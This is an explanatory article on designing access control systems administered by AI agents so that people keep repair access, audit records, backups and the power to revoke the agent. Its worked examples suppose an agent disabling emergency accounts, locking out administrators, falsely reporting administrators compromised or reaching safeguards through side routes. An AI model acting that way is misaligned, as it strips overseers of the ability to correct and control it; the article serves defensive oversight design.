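# Keeping access control systems recoverable by people when AI agents administer them

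## Access control, AI administrators and what recovery requires

An access control system consists of the software that controls what each person or program may do on an organisation's computers, and the accounts, roles and rules that software stores. It determines whether a payroll clerk can open the salary file, whether a contractor can sign in from a private phone, and whether the program that makes the nightly backups can also delete them. Companies now let AI agents help administer these systems. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has set in plain language. Using agents saves labour but carries an unusual risk, because an agent that makes a bad change may also remove the access people need to correct it.

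### How access control works

An account is the system's record of one person or program. Signing in requires a credential that proves the right to use the account, such as a password, a code sent to a phone, or a hardware key (a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge). Many organisations require two different kinds of proof, which is called multifactor authentication. A service account belongs to a program, which usually signs in with a stored secret because nobody is there to type a code.

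A permission allows one kind of operation on a set of objects, such as resetting the passwords of the sales staff. Assigning thousands of permissions one at a time is impractical, so administrators group them into roles and assign the roles to accounts or groups. In Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in and account service, the most powerful role is Global Administrator. Rules add conditions to this access. For example, a sign-in rule can require a second factor or admit only laptops that the company manages.

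When an administrator opens the cloud console, the browser goes to the sign-in service, which checks the credential and evaluates every sign-in rule that applies to the account. If all the checks pass, the service issues a token, a string that proves to other services that its bearer may act, often for a long time and without a password. The browser attaches the token to each later request, and the receiving service looks up the account's roles to decide whether to carry out the request. An administrator can therefore write a rule that bars their own account and not notice until the token expires.

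Many organisations use a single sign-in service to authenticate their staff on several platforms, an arrangement known as federation. Staff have fewer passwords to remember, but if the service fails, they can be locked out of all those platforms at once.

Administrators change all these settings through the control plane, the part of a cloud service through which people and programs configure it. The term comes from network routers. According to *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a router's data plane moves packets, and its control plane creates and distributes the policies for moving them. In a cloud service, launching a virtual server is a control-plane action, while the running server belongs to the data plane. According to AWS's resilience guidance, control planes tend to have more components and more dependencies than data planes. If the control plane fails,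 a company's website can keep serving customers while nobody at the company can change any settings.

### What AI agents administer in 2026

Okta, which sells sign-in and account management, offers a service that lets a language model do much of an administrator's work. The service, called the Okta Managed MCP Server, is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. It is in Early Access, so customers can switch it on before general release. According to Okta, an administrator types a request into a program such as the code editor VS Code, which connects the language model to Okta's server. The server verifies the session, checks the scopes (the categories of operation that the token permits), checks that the inputs match a fixed format and carries out the operation.

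According to Okta's *User management*, an agent can create and deactivate accounts, and permanently delete accounts that are already inactive. A single sample request creates an account for a new manager, moves an employee to the sales department under that manager, and deactivates and then permanently deletes a leftover test account. Okta's *Policy management* describes the same powers over sign-in rules, with a confirmation step before a whole policy is deleted. On 11 November, Okta (2026) added the ability to suspend and unlock users, reset their sign-in factors, and edit the rules that automatically place people in groups.

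Microsoft gives its Conditional Access optimization agent less freedom. Microsoft says the agent runs every 24 hours, looks for new users and applications that no sign-in rule covers, and drafts rules for them. By default it creates new rules without asking, but only in report-only mode, which blocks nobody. It changes an existing rule only after an administrator approves. It also looks for rules with no exceptions, which Microsoft lists as a possible cause of lockout. A newer agent, which Microsoft put into public preview in November, recommends protections against phishing on similar terms (Microsoft, 2026). Virtualization Review's *AI Agents Taking Over the World* (2026) also describes an Access Review Agent that helps managers decide who should keep access to an application.

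Agents can also trim unused permissions. DevToCash's *Build an IAM Right-Sizing Agent* (2026) is an unsigned tutorial, so it is better evidence of what an engineer can build than of what companies run. Its agent reads AWS's records of which permissions a role has used and drafts a narrower policy. It then runs an AWS check to prove that the draft grants nothing the old policy did not, though a draft that granted no permissions at all would also pass. Finally, it proposes the draft as a change to the organisation's infrastructure code, the text files from which tools such as Terraform build a cloud configuration.

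Administrators have long automated such chores with scripts. A script with a bad line can do as much damage as any agent, but a script is a fixed list of steps, so a reviewer can find the bad line before anyone runs it. Okta markets its server partly as a way to avoid writing and maintaining one-off scripts, because the model chooses the steps instead. Microsoft notes in its security advice that agents plan and chain actions across systems while no single person approves each step. Reviewers therefore have no finished script to check in advance. Testing is a poor substitute for that review. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the argument that developers cannot test every case when an agent handles thousands of tasks a day. AWS was launching a rival to such testing at the time, but the argument seems hard to dispute.

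A request in plain language can cover more accounts than the administrator intends. When Okta (2025) introduced an earlier, open-source version of its server, one of the sample requests was "Deactivate all users who tried to log in within the last 30 minutes." An administrator responding to an attack would presumably mean only the suspicious users. Taken literally, the request also covers every colleague who has just signed in to help, and quite possibly the administrator who typed it. Checking the format of the inputs would not catch the problem, because each resulting command is well formed.

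### Mistakes that block their own repair

Most mistakes in computing, such as an agent deleting a web server or setting a wrong price, don't stop administrators from signing in to fix them. A mistake in access control can, because administrators must sign in to remove a bad sign-in rule, and that rule may block them.

Microsoft's guidance on emergency access lists several ways an organisation can lose all administrative access. The federated sign-in service can go down, or a mobile network can fail so that administrators' phones stop receiving codes. An organisation can also lose access without an outage. Entra ID blocks deletion of the last Global Administrator account, but someone can still delete or disable that account in the organisation's on-premises directory.

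Microsoft's list includes a deadlock that two reasonable security measures can create together. A company decides that nobody should hold administrator powers all the time, so its administrators must activate their roles when they need them. It also requires a second person to approve each activation. If the company has not named any approvers, Entra ID falls back on administrators whose roles are currently active. If there are none, no one can approve an activation, and the company is locked out. The same thing happens if none of the named approvers are still in the directory. An agent that deletes the accounts of departed staff could therefore trigger the deadlock without touching an administrator's account.

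Microsoft's remedy is the emergency account, also called a break-glass account, which is a highly privileged account that an organisation keeps for when normal sign-in fails. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that without one, a broad mistake in a sign-in rule or a broken approval chain leaves "no recovery path".

Lockout means nobody who could repair the system can get in. Loss of audit means the record of administrative actions is missing or open to tampering, so people who do get in cannot tell what to repair. Irreversible deletion means data, keys or accounts are gone and no copy remains to restore.

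### Recoverable, reversible and least-privileged

An agent can be unsafe even if everything it does can be undone, because reversible actions can still leave the system in a state from which people cannot recover it. An action that takes the system from state *s* to state *s′* is reversible if some sequence of operations leads from *s′* back to *s*. The system is recoverable if, whatever the agent has done, people can return it to an acceptable state, not necessarily *s*, without the agent's help. At *s′*, they can use only the accounts, devices and permissions that still work there.

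A reversible action can still leave a system that people can't recover. Any administrator can easily re-enable a disabled account, but if every administrator's account is disabled, no administrator can sign in to re-enable them. The agent could reverse the change if its own account still works, but people can't rely on that when the agent is malfunctioning or an attacker controls it. It is also common for an irreversible action to leave the system recoverable. If someone destroys the secret a backup program uses to sign in, that secret can't be restored, but an administrator can issue another in a minute.

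Recovery requires someone with repair rights, the smallest set of permissions with which a person can restore everyone else's access and undo bad changes. That person also needs a working repair path, the chain of credentials, devices, networks and tools through which to use those rights. The rights are of little use if, for example, the hardware key is in a building whose electronic door depends on the failed sign-in service. Where an emergency account relies on a shared device for its second factor, Microsoft advises checking that the device can communicate over two network paths with no common point of failure. AWS recommends recovery mechanisms that need the fewest changes at the moment of failure, because changes go through the control plane, which may also have failed. Arranging the repair rights and path in advance, including any emergency account, reduces the number of changes needed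 at that point.

Security staff have long limited damage by giving each account only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. Vendors also apply it to AI agents. Microsoft advises narrow roles built around single tasks. Okta limits an agent to the scopes of its connection, so even a super admin cannot change a policy through a read-only connection. In November Microsoft (2026) extended temporary, on-demand privileges to AI agents. These measures help, because an agent that cannot edit sign-in rules cannot lock anyone out by editing them.

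Least privilege does not make a system recoverable, however, because it limits the number of things an agent can do but not the harm the worst of them could cause. An agent whose only permission is to edit sign-in rules can still lock out the whole company. The field's traditional definition of safety does not rule out lockouts either. *Assessment of Access Control Systems*, a 2006 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a state of access control safe if no permission can leak to an unauthorised party, so a system in which nobody has any permissions counts as safe.

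The two aims can conflict, most sharply over emergency accounts. Microsoft recommends that these accounts hold the Global Administrator role permanently and be exempt from sign-in rules that could block them. To an agent instructed to reduce excess privilege, such an account looks like the worst violation in the directory because it is all-powerful, exempt from the rules and idle for months. A thief who obtained its credentials would control the company's systems, so Microsoft recommends an alert on every use. But the account has to keep its privilege while idle so that people can use it to regain access in an emergency.

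Organizations therefore need a way to state which changes are unacceptable, however limited the agent's permissions and however reasonable its purpose. Computer scientists do this with invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after every action. A crude example is "at least one person can edit the sign-in rules". If the condition holds at the start, and a check outside the agent refuses every action that would break it, the condition will hold after any sequence of actions, so nobody has to predict the agent's plan. This reasoning applies only to changes that the check examines. Keys also get lost and services fail, so a useful invariant must leave a margin for such failures. Recoverability requires five invariants, which cover people's access, the audit record, deletion, the withdrawal of the agent's own access, and the protection of the safeguards themselves.

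### A small organisation as an example

Consider a company that keeps its servers, its data and its access rules on one cloud platform.

- Three administrators hold repair rights. They sign in through the company sign-in service, and a sign-in rule admits them only from company-managed laptops.
- Two emergency accounts, E1 and E2, also hold repair rights. Each uses a hardware key, and the company stores the two keys at separate sites. Both accounts sign in directly to the platform, without the company sign-in service, and both are exempt from the laptop rule.
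- One AI agent may edit sign-in rules and disable unused accounts. It has no other administrative permissions.
- The platform sends its logs to a separate archive.
- Backups go to a vault that holds each one for 14 days before anybody can destroy it.

The emergency accounts follow Microsoft's advice closely. There are at least two, they do not rely on federation, they use a different sign-in method from the administrators' usual one, and their credentials are kept in separate secure places. The agent's access is also modest by the standards of least privilege, since it has two permissions and needs both for its work.

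Now suppose the agent notices that two accounts are exempt from the laptop rule and removes the exemption, as many security reviews would recommend. The next morning all three administrators sign in as usual, so nothing seems wrong. But all five accounts now depend on the software that certifies company laptops, and if it fails, nobody can sign in to any of them. Until then, any administrator could reverse the change in seconds, but none of them knows about it.

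Or suppose the agent leaves the rule alone and goes through the list of unused accounts. E1 and E2 have not signed in for months, so it disables both. Microsoft's guidance requires that the credentials of emergency accounts be exempt from any automated clean-up for lack of use. It also asks for a test at least every 90 days. A company that keeps to that schedule but has no alert for the change could take almost three months to discover that both accounts are disabled.

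## The five invariants, stated so that they can be checked

A program can test an invariant only if the invariant refers to facts the program can look up. Those facts make up the system state *s*. To judge recoverability, the program needs to know

- which people the organisation trusts to make repairs,
- which credentials open which accounts,
- which permissions each account has,
- which components each account and credential depends on,
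- what the log of administrative actions contains, and
- which copies of data and settings are in storage.

Checking the invariants requires a clock, since three of the five set time limits. Information about dependencies takes the most work to collect, because permission tables don't show, for example, that two hardware keys are in the same safe.

Before an action runs, the check computes the state the action would produce and evaluates five formulas on that state. If any formula is false, the check refuses the action. Some of the formulas mention the agent's reach, Reach(*s*), which is the set of everything the agent can change in state *s*, including whatever it could change after granting more permissions to itself or to another program it controls.

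### The access invariant

Enough people must keep repair rights even when any one component they depend on is down. Let *N*(*s*, *c*) be the largest number of people who can use repair rights at the same time while component *c* is down, each with a different account and credential. Then

Access(*s*): *N*(*s*, *c*) ≥ *k* for every component *c*.

Requiring different credentials prevents double counting. If ten people know the combination of a safe containing one hardware key, only one of them can sign in with it.

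In this example, the small company has three administrators and two emergency accounts, E1 and E2, and *k* is 2. The administrators need both the company sign-in service and the software that manages laptops, while E1 and E2 need only their own hardware keys. Each key is held by a different person who is not one of the administrators, so the five accounts let five people work at once. The agent disables E2 as unused and later applies the laptop rule to E1. The table gives *N* for each component.

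| Component that is down | At the start | After the agent disables E2 | After it also applies the laptop rule to E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Company sign-in service | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Laptop management | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E1's hardware key | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| E2's hardware key | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At the start the smallest number is 2, the minimum the invariant allows. Once E2 is disabled, four accounts still have repair rights, but three of them go through the sign-in service, so only E1 remains if that service fails. A check that computes *N* would therefore prevent the agent from disabling E2. Without a check, the agent goes on to apply the laptop rule to E1. All four accounts then depend on laptop management, and a fault there locks everybody out.

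The organisation has to choose *k*. With *k* = 1, the invariant can hold while the only person able to make repairs is on a long flight. A high *k* requires more accounts with full privileges, each of which somebody could steal, and the check will start to block ordinary work such as closing departing staff's accounts.

The list of components matters just as much, because the check covers only the failure of listed components. Every account depends on the cloud platform, so if the platform is on the list, *N* is zero and no configuration passes. The company has to leave it off and accept that nobody can make repairs while the platform is down.

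The formula also assumes one fault at a time. Microsoft tells organisations to use emergency accounts only from a designated secure workstation. If the company owns one such machine, E1 and E2 share it. If that workstation fails, the three administrators can still sign in, so the invariant holds. If the sign-in service is down too, nobody can get in. To check that it could survive any two faults at once, the company would have to test every pair of components.

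Real failures can break the invariant without any action by the agent. While the sign-in service is down, only E1 and E2 work, and one lost key would leave a single person. The check should then refuse any action that lowers *N* further, but allow actions that raise it.

### Absent people and shared failures

Computer scientists have studied a simpler requirement of this kind for twenty years. Li, Tripunitara and Wang proposed it in 2006 in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control* and published a longer version in 2009. They formed the idea after Hurricane Katrina, reasoning that an emergency can keep employees away from work just when an organisation needs several teams of them.

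Their resiliency policy, rp⟨*P*, *n*, *d*, *t*⟩, has four parameters (they write *s* for *n*, but here *s* is the state). *P* is the set of permissions that a task needs. A system satisfies the policy if, after any *n* users are removed, there are still *d* teams that share no members, each team has at most *t* members, and each team's members together hold every permission in *P*.

Their worked example is an office where releasing funds takes three permissions: to endorse the request, to issue the cheque and to log the transaction. Five people work there, and three of them can endorse. If any one person is away, the rest can still form two separate teams. If two of the endorsers are away, the rest can form only one team, and if all three are away, nobody can release funds.

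How hard such a policy is to check depends on its parameters. If one team of any size is enough, the check takes linear time, because the checker only has to count the users who hold each permission and see whether the smallest count is greater than *n*. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Li and colleagues also place it in coNP^NP, because the checker must show that a suitable set of teams exists for every set of absentees.

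Moderately sized cases are manageable in practice. Li and colleagues noticed that if the system can spare a user who holds many permissions, it can also spare one who holds only some of the same permissions, so a program can skip most combinations. With 100 users and eight absences, this cut the combinations from about 190 billion to about 87,000. Their program took about two seconds on a Pentium 4 computer for 80 to 100 users, ten permissions, three absences and four teams. It did not scale beyond about eight teams.

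A later paper, *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control* (Crampton, Gutin and Watrigant, 2016), treats people with identical permissions as interchangeable, so a program need only count how many people of each kind are away. The computation then grows explosively only with the number of permissions and with the number of absences or teams, whichever is smaller. With three permissions and one absence, the method examines at most 2⁸ = 256 cases. With ten permissions, the bound rises to 2¹⁰²⁴, so the method helps only when there are few permissions.

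Repair rights are usually the easiest case, because an emergency account gives one person all of them. When each team is one person, the policy holds exactly when at least *n* + *d* people have every permission in *P*.

For the small company, though, a resiliency policy gives the wrong answer. With E2 disabled, four accounts have full repair rights. If any two are removed, two remain, so the company satisfies rp⟨repair rights, 2, 2, 1⟩. But a sign-in failure removes three at once. The policy cannot represent this because its state contains only users and their permissions, not the services the users share. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) describes a variant in which an adversary removes relationships instead of users, and reports that it is complete for Π₂ᵖ, also written coNP^NP. The variant is a little closer to modelling a failed dependency, but its relationships connect people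 in a social graph, not accounts to the services they depend on.

Adding dependencies to the check takes little extra work if the organisation plans for one fault at a time, because the check needs only one count per component. Planning for several simultaneous faults takes more work, since fifty components make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. When the number of simultaneous faults can vary, finding a combination that locks everybody out is the hitting set problem, which Crampton and colleagues use to prove one of their hardness results. For most organisations, testing single faults and the most likely pairs seems a sensible compromise.

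### The audit invariant

The audit invariant requires a record of every administrative action in a place where the agent can neither alter nor stop it. Let *L*(*s*) be the log in state *s*. Then

Audit(*s*) holds if and only if *L*(*s*) contains a record of every administrative action whose age is between *δ* and *T*log, and Reach(*s*) contains neither *L*(*s*) nor any setting that controls what enters it.

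The delay *δ* is the time a record may take to reach the archive. If records are sent hourly, an agent that damages the machine holding them can destroy up to an hour of evidence. Setting *δ* to zero prevents this loss, because an action then runs only after the archive has its record, but it also stops all administration whenever the archive is down.

The retention time *T*log must be longer than the organisation might take to notice a problem. *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a recommendation on logging from France's data protection authority, CNIL, advises keeping logs for six months to a year. It suggests storing them on separate equipment where applications can add entries but not overwrite existing ones, and recommends that organisations sign and time-stamp the logs on creation. Each entry should identify the individual author, the time, the kind of operation and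 the data concerned.

A log entry that identifies a change may not contain enough to undo it. An administrator who reads "Agent edited sign-in rule 12" knows which rule changed but not what it used to contain. For access control settings, the record therefore needs the old value as well as the new one.

### The deletion invariant

Nothing may disappear for good until people have had a set time to notice and reverse the deletion. Formally,

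Deletion(*s*) holds if, for every protected object deleted less than *T*hold ago, storage contains a copy that people can restore it from and that is not in Reach(*s*).

The hold has to cover the time people need to notice the loss, stop the agent and restore the object. The example company's vault keeps backups for 14 days. That is probably enough for a customer database that staff open every morning, but too short for financial accounts that they read once a quarter. A very long hold uses more storage and may break the law if the backups contain personal data.

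The organisation must also decide which objects to protect. Stolen passwords and tokens need no hold, because they should stop working immediately and an administrator can issue new ones. A key that decrypts the backups needs a hold more than almost anything else, because destroying it makes the backups useless.

Keeping a copy does not guarantee full recovery. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly what an agent has changed: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or program restoring it can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The deletion invariant provides the record, and the access invariant provides people who can write it back. Neither helps once an outsider has seen a file that the agent published, so publishing and sending need separate limits.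 Waghmare and Sufi also point out that restoring an old copy can erase a colleague's later work, which is another reason not to rely on a long hold in place of prompt detection.

The copies must also survive whatever destroyed the originals. An agent can't delete a backup while it is disconnected from the organisation's network. CNIL (2024), in a security guide, recommends keeping at least one such offline backup and regularly testing that staff can restore from it.

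### The revocation invariant

People must be able to withdraw the agent's access within a set time, without its cooperation. Let Cred(*s*) be the set of working credentials available to the agent. The set has to include those of every account it has created and every secret it could have read, as well as its own. Then

Revocation(*s*): at least *r* people can each ensure that Cred(*s*) is empty within *T*rev, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

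Token lifetimes often determine *T*rev. If a service accepts a token for an hour without checking with the sign-in service that it is still valid, an agent can keep working for up to an hour after its account is disabled. At one command a second, it can issue up to 3,600 commands in that time. Shorter lifetimes reduce the damage but force the agent to renew its token more often, so a brief outage of the sign-in service can stop it halfway through a change.

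The number *r* also needs thought, because the organisation must wait if only one person can stop the agent, while a prankster or a thief can halt important work if everyone can. Stopping an agent is usually less dangerous than running one, so it makes sense to give this power to more people than have full repair rights.

### The guard invariant

The guard invariant is needed because the other four fail if the agent can switch off the safeguards. Let *G* be the set of safeguards: the check, the values of *k* and the time limits, the log archive, the backup vault's settings, and the emergency accounts and their exemption rules.

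Guard(*s*): no member of *G* is in Reach(*s*).

The example company fails it before the agent does anything. The agent is allowed to disable unused accounts and edit sign-in rules, so it can disable E1 and E2 or remove their exemption. The company can narrow the agent's role to exclude the two accounts and the exemption, or add a check that refuses any agent command affecting them. If it adds a check, it must also ensure that the agent cannot reconfigure that check.

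The guard invariant would have prevented both of the agent's harmful changes. The company would still need the access invariant, because the guard protects only what is in *G*. The agent could still disable the three administrators' ordinary accounts, perhaps because they had gone unused in August. That would leave only the two emergency accounts, and if one key were then lost, only one person would still have access.

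The hard part of this formula is determining what the agent can "reach". If the analysis leaves out a route, such as a deployment tool that runs with higher permissions and accepts the agent's files, the formula appears true when it is false. But *G* grows if it includes every setting that might matter, until the agent can do no useful work. For some access control models, the agent's reach is undecidable, meaning that no program can compute it in every case.

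### Recoverability in temporal logic

The five formulas describe single states, but recoverability concerns what can happen next. Temporal logic can state it directly. In the branching-time logic CTL, AG means "at every point of every possible future" and EF means "in at least one possible future, at some point". Write Good for the set of acceptable states. Then

AG EF Good

means that from every state the system can reach, some sequence of events leads back to an acceptable one. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, puts claims of this type in a third class beside "always" and "eventually". In Computer Things the gloss on "always possible" is that whatever anyone has done in the system, they can make the thing happen again.

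AG EF Good is too weak for an AI administrator, because the sequence of actions that leads back to a good state may include the agent's own. In the company example, once E2 is disabled and the laptop rule applies to E1, a failure of laptop management leaves no person able to sign in. The agent can still sign in and has permission to edit the sign-in rules, so it could remove the laptop rule and let everybody back in. AG EF Good is therefore true even though the company depends on the agent to restore access.

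Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, provide the operator this situation needs. They treat a system as a game in which every player chooses a move at each step. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩F Good means that the players in group *A* have a strategy that leads to a good state whatever the other players do. Recoverability then becomes

AG ⟨⟨people⟩⟩F Good.

The paper calls the CTL version "collaborative possibility" and the stronger version "adversarial possibility". In its example, several processors share memory. The CTL formula guarantees only that the processors could cooperate to let one of them read and write. The stronger formula guarantees that processor access whatever the others do.

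Neither formula has a deadline, so a company counts as recoverable under both even if repairs would take ten years. *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (2021) adds a deadline to the collaborative version by requiring that, from every reachable bad state, the system can reach a safe state within *k* steps (a different *k* from the one in the access invariant). An organisation could add a deadline to the strategic version in the same way.

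Recoverability has to be stated in terms of strategies, although banning bad states would be simpler, because whether a state is bad depends on what people can do from it. If two systems are identical except that the second has no emergency account, every history of the second is also a possible history of the first, in which nobody uses the account. Any rule that holds for every history of the first system therefore holds for every history of the second, yet only the first is recoverable. So no rule about individual histories, including a ban on a fixed list of states, can express recoverability.

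This is an instance of a general result. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) explains that linear-time temporal logic, which describes individual histories, has no formula meaning "always possibly *P*". But it also shows that for any particular system, one can write a formula that is valid exactly when *P* is always possible in that system. An organisation can therefore ban bad states, as long as it first works out which repairs its system allows and repeats this whenever those repairs change.

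The calculation starts with the good states and works backwards. It adds every state from which people can force the next step into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Every reachable state left outside the set is a trap. Alur and colleagues show that the time needed grows linearly with the size of the game. But each on/off setting doubles the number of states in the game, so a hundred settings give more than 10³⁰ states.

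Alur and colleagues show that the problem is generally undecidable when players have only partial information about the state, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Administrators have only partial information after an incident if the log is missing. They cannot follow a strategy that begins "undo whatever the agent changed last night" if they cannot find out what the agent changed.

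Lamport also objects to possibility claims in general, arguing that it is of little use to know that a user might press the letter Q. He says such claims may tell us nothing about a system, although they help to test whether a mathematical model of it is sensible. That seems right for events nobody intends to cause. In recovery, however, people badly want the event to happen and will take any open route, so it is worth proving that a route exists.

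The five invariants replace this huge calculation with conditions that a program can check on one state at a time. The access invariant gives people a first move. The audit record tells them what to undo, and the deletion hold ensures that something is left to restore. Revocation stops the agent from reversing their work, and the guard keeps all of these in place until they are needed. The argument assumes that no more faults occur than the organisation planned for, and that

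*T*hold ≥ time to notice + *T*rev + time to repair.

The time to notice is the weakest term, because it is the only one an organisation can't set.

### Conflicts with security and privacy

Each safeguard creates a risk because it gives someone extra power or keeps extra data. The strongest objection is to emergency accounts, because a thief needs to steal only one of them.

The best practical reply is that an account can be exempt from the rules and still be well protected. Early guidance for Entra ID exempted emergency accounts from multifactor authentication, according to Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, but they are no longer exempt. Microsoft now recommends passkeys, which resist phishing, and asks for a review after every use to establish whether it was a drill, an emergency or misuse. An attacker would have to take a hardware key from a safe and then avoid an alert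 that fires on any sign-in. An ordinary administrator's account, which is used every day, is arguably an easier target.

Li and colleagues go further by combining resilience with separation of duty, the rule that no one person may complete a sensitive task alone. Their policy requires at least *k* people to act together and still tolerates *n* absences. If *k* is 2, *n* is 1 and the task needs three permissions, three people are enough, each holding a different pair. Any two of them can complete the task, but a thief with one account cannot. Splitting repair rights this way achieves nothing unless the platform itself requires a second approval, because anyone who can assign roles can assign themselves the missing ones. A small company is probably better off protecting these rights with strong keys and alerts that are hard to miss.

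Logs and held copies can conflict with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and a record that nobody can delete seems to rule that out. Blockchains, shared ledgers designed so that nobody can rewrite old entries, are the clearest example. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The EDPB (2026) reports that erasure and immutability came up repeatedly in the consultation. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the board acknowledges that correcting personal data may sometimes require erasing the old entry as well as adding a new one.

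The audit invariant requires a record that the agent cannot change or delete for a period of *T*log, after which the organisation can and should delete it. CNIL recommends logs that applications cannot overwrite and, in the same document, limits on how long to keep them, so at least one regulator treats the two as compatible. It accepts that logs often unavoidably keep some personal data after the main system has deleted it, and asks organisations to keep this extra period short. Keeping logs for up to three years can be justified where they also serve to deter misuse by staff.

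Organisations can also keep most personal data out of the log. Where the main system holds data for less than six months, CNIL recommends using pseudonyms in the log or, failing that, a tool that automatically purges expired entries. Pseudonyms are safer for an organisation with an AI administrator, because a purging tool has permission to delete evidence. Such a tool therefore belongs in *G*, out of the agent's reach.

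The deletion hold is harder to reconcile with erasure, because its purpose is to keep what somebody has asked to remove. Delaying an erasure by 14 days is easier to defend than delaying it by a year. The organisation can set a shorter *T*hold for personal data than for encryption keys and access rules, which contain little of it.

The last conflict arises when an attacker takes over an administrator's account. Security staff need to disable the account immediately, and a check that blocked them because too few people would keep repair rights would protect the attacker. Properly understood, the access invariant does not require this block. It counts people who can make repairs, and an attacker is not one of them, so the theft has already lowered the count and disabling the account does not lower it further.

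A program cannot determine which accounts are stolen, however. If it relies on the agent's reports, a malfunctioning agent can report every administrator as compromised and lock them all out. The organisation therefore needs enough spare capacity for the check to allow urgent removals without judging the reason. In the example company, the agent could suspend any two of the three administrators without *N* falling below 2. It could not suspend all three, so a person using an emergency account would have to decide whether to suspend the last one.

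The company has no spare emergency account. If a thief takes E1's key, disabling E1 leaves only E2 to use if the sign-in service goes down. People should disable E1 anyway and issue a replacement as fast as they can. A third emergency account, with its key at a third site, would let them disable E1 without breaking the invariant, but they would have one more key to guard.

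## What theory can prove about a permission change before it happens

No program can determine, for every access control system, whether any sequence of an agent's permission edits could do harm. A company can still have a program test each proposed edit against an invariant, a property that must always remain true. If a few conditions hold, this protects the company against every harmful sequence of edits.

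### Why no program can predict every leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes access control as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects are also objects, so they can have rights over one another and themselves. A fixed set of commands, none containing loops, changes the table. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, performs a short list of operations, such as entering or deleting a right or creating a subject.

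A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell of the access table that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Owners can always give away access to their own files, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the table before checking its safety. For an AI administrator, that means removing the people and checking what the agent could do alone.

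The proof shows that such a table can act as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues build the tape from a chain of subjects, each of which owns the next. If the third square of the tape contains the symbol X, the third subject has a right called X over itself. The subject at the machine's current position has one more right, which records the machine's internal state. Each move of the machine is one command that changes the symbol, removes the old state right and gives a neighbouring subject a right for the new state. When the machine runs past the last square, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could decide every safety question could therefore also tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach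 its final state, which no program can do.

Severe restrictions on the commands can make the problem decidable. If each command performs only one operation, no command can both create a subject and give it rights. New subjects are then almost useless for causing a leak, so the shortest sequence of commands that causes one has a bounded length, and a program can check every sequence up to that length. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected an error in the 1976 proof that this case is in NP. Few real systems qualify, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. If commands can't create anything, the table stays finite and safety is decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A company therefore can't make the question easy by capping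 its number of accounts.

It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can recognise every unambiguous grammar, but designers have a test that accepts only unambiguous grammars, although it rejects some unambiguous ones too. Similarly, a check on permission changes can approve only safe changes if it is allowed to reject some safe ones.

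### Proving that someone keeps access

A system could prevent every leak by locking everyone out, so the company also needs to know whether enough people will always have access. In *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, Li, Mitchell and Winsborough showed that a program can check this in polynomial time for a useful class of systems.

In trust management, an organisation lets others decide part of who gets access. A typical statement gives access to everyone whom the personnel department lists as a manager. The analyst marks which parts of the policy other people could change. To find out who is certain to keep access, a program removes every statement that somebody could delete and checks who still has access. In the policy language analysed here, adding statements never takes access away, so anyone who has access in this minimal state has it in every state the system can reach. The calculation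 takes at most cubic time in the size of the policy. In one example, Alice keeps access because she is a manager and nobody can remove the statements her access depends on. Bob may lose his because it depends on a statement that Alice can withdraw. The method can also check whether a role will always have at least *n* members, which is close to the access invariant.

In the small company's minimal state, nobody can sign in, because the agent can disable any unused account and edit any sign-in rule. If the company puts E1, E2 and their exemption out of the agent's reach, two people can still sign in, but a lost key would leave only one, which is below the required *k* of 2. With a third protected emergency account, at least two people can make repairs whatever the agent does and whichever single component fails. This proves the access invariant for every sequence of the agent's actions without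 checking any of them. The method needs one adjustment: because adding a sign-in rule can take access away, the minimal state must include the worst rules the agent could add.

Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* considers large organisations, such as a bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, where one security officer must delegate much of the work. It translates two kinds of delegation into the trust-management language. Questions about a fixed list of people, or about whether a role always has a member, again take polynomial time. Questions that compare two groups that can both change, such as whether everyone with access to the office will always be an employee, are coNP-complete, so there is no known fast method for every case.

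Under realistic rules for assigning roles, it can be computationally hard to determine whether a given user could ever obtain a given role. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete when administrators can revoke roles and the rules include conditions such as "not already a cashier". The shortest sequence of role additions and removals that gives the user the target role may be exponentially long. Without revocation, the problem is NP-complete. It can be solved in polynomial time if the rules have neither negative conditions nor mutually exclusive roles, or if they have no preconditions at all, as in the Oracle database.

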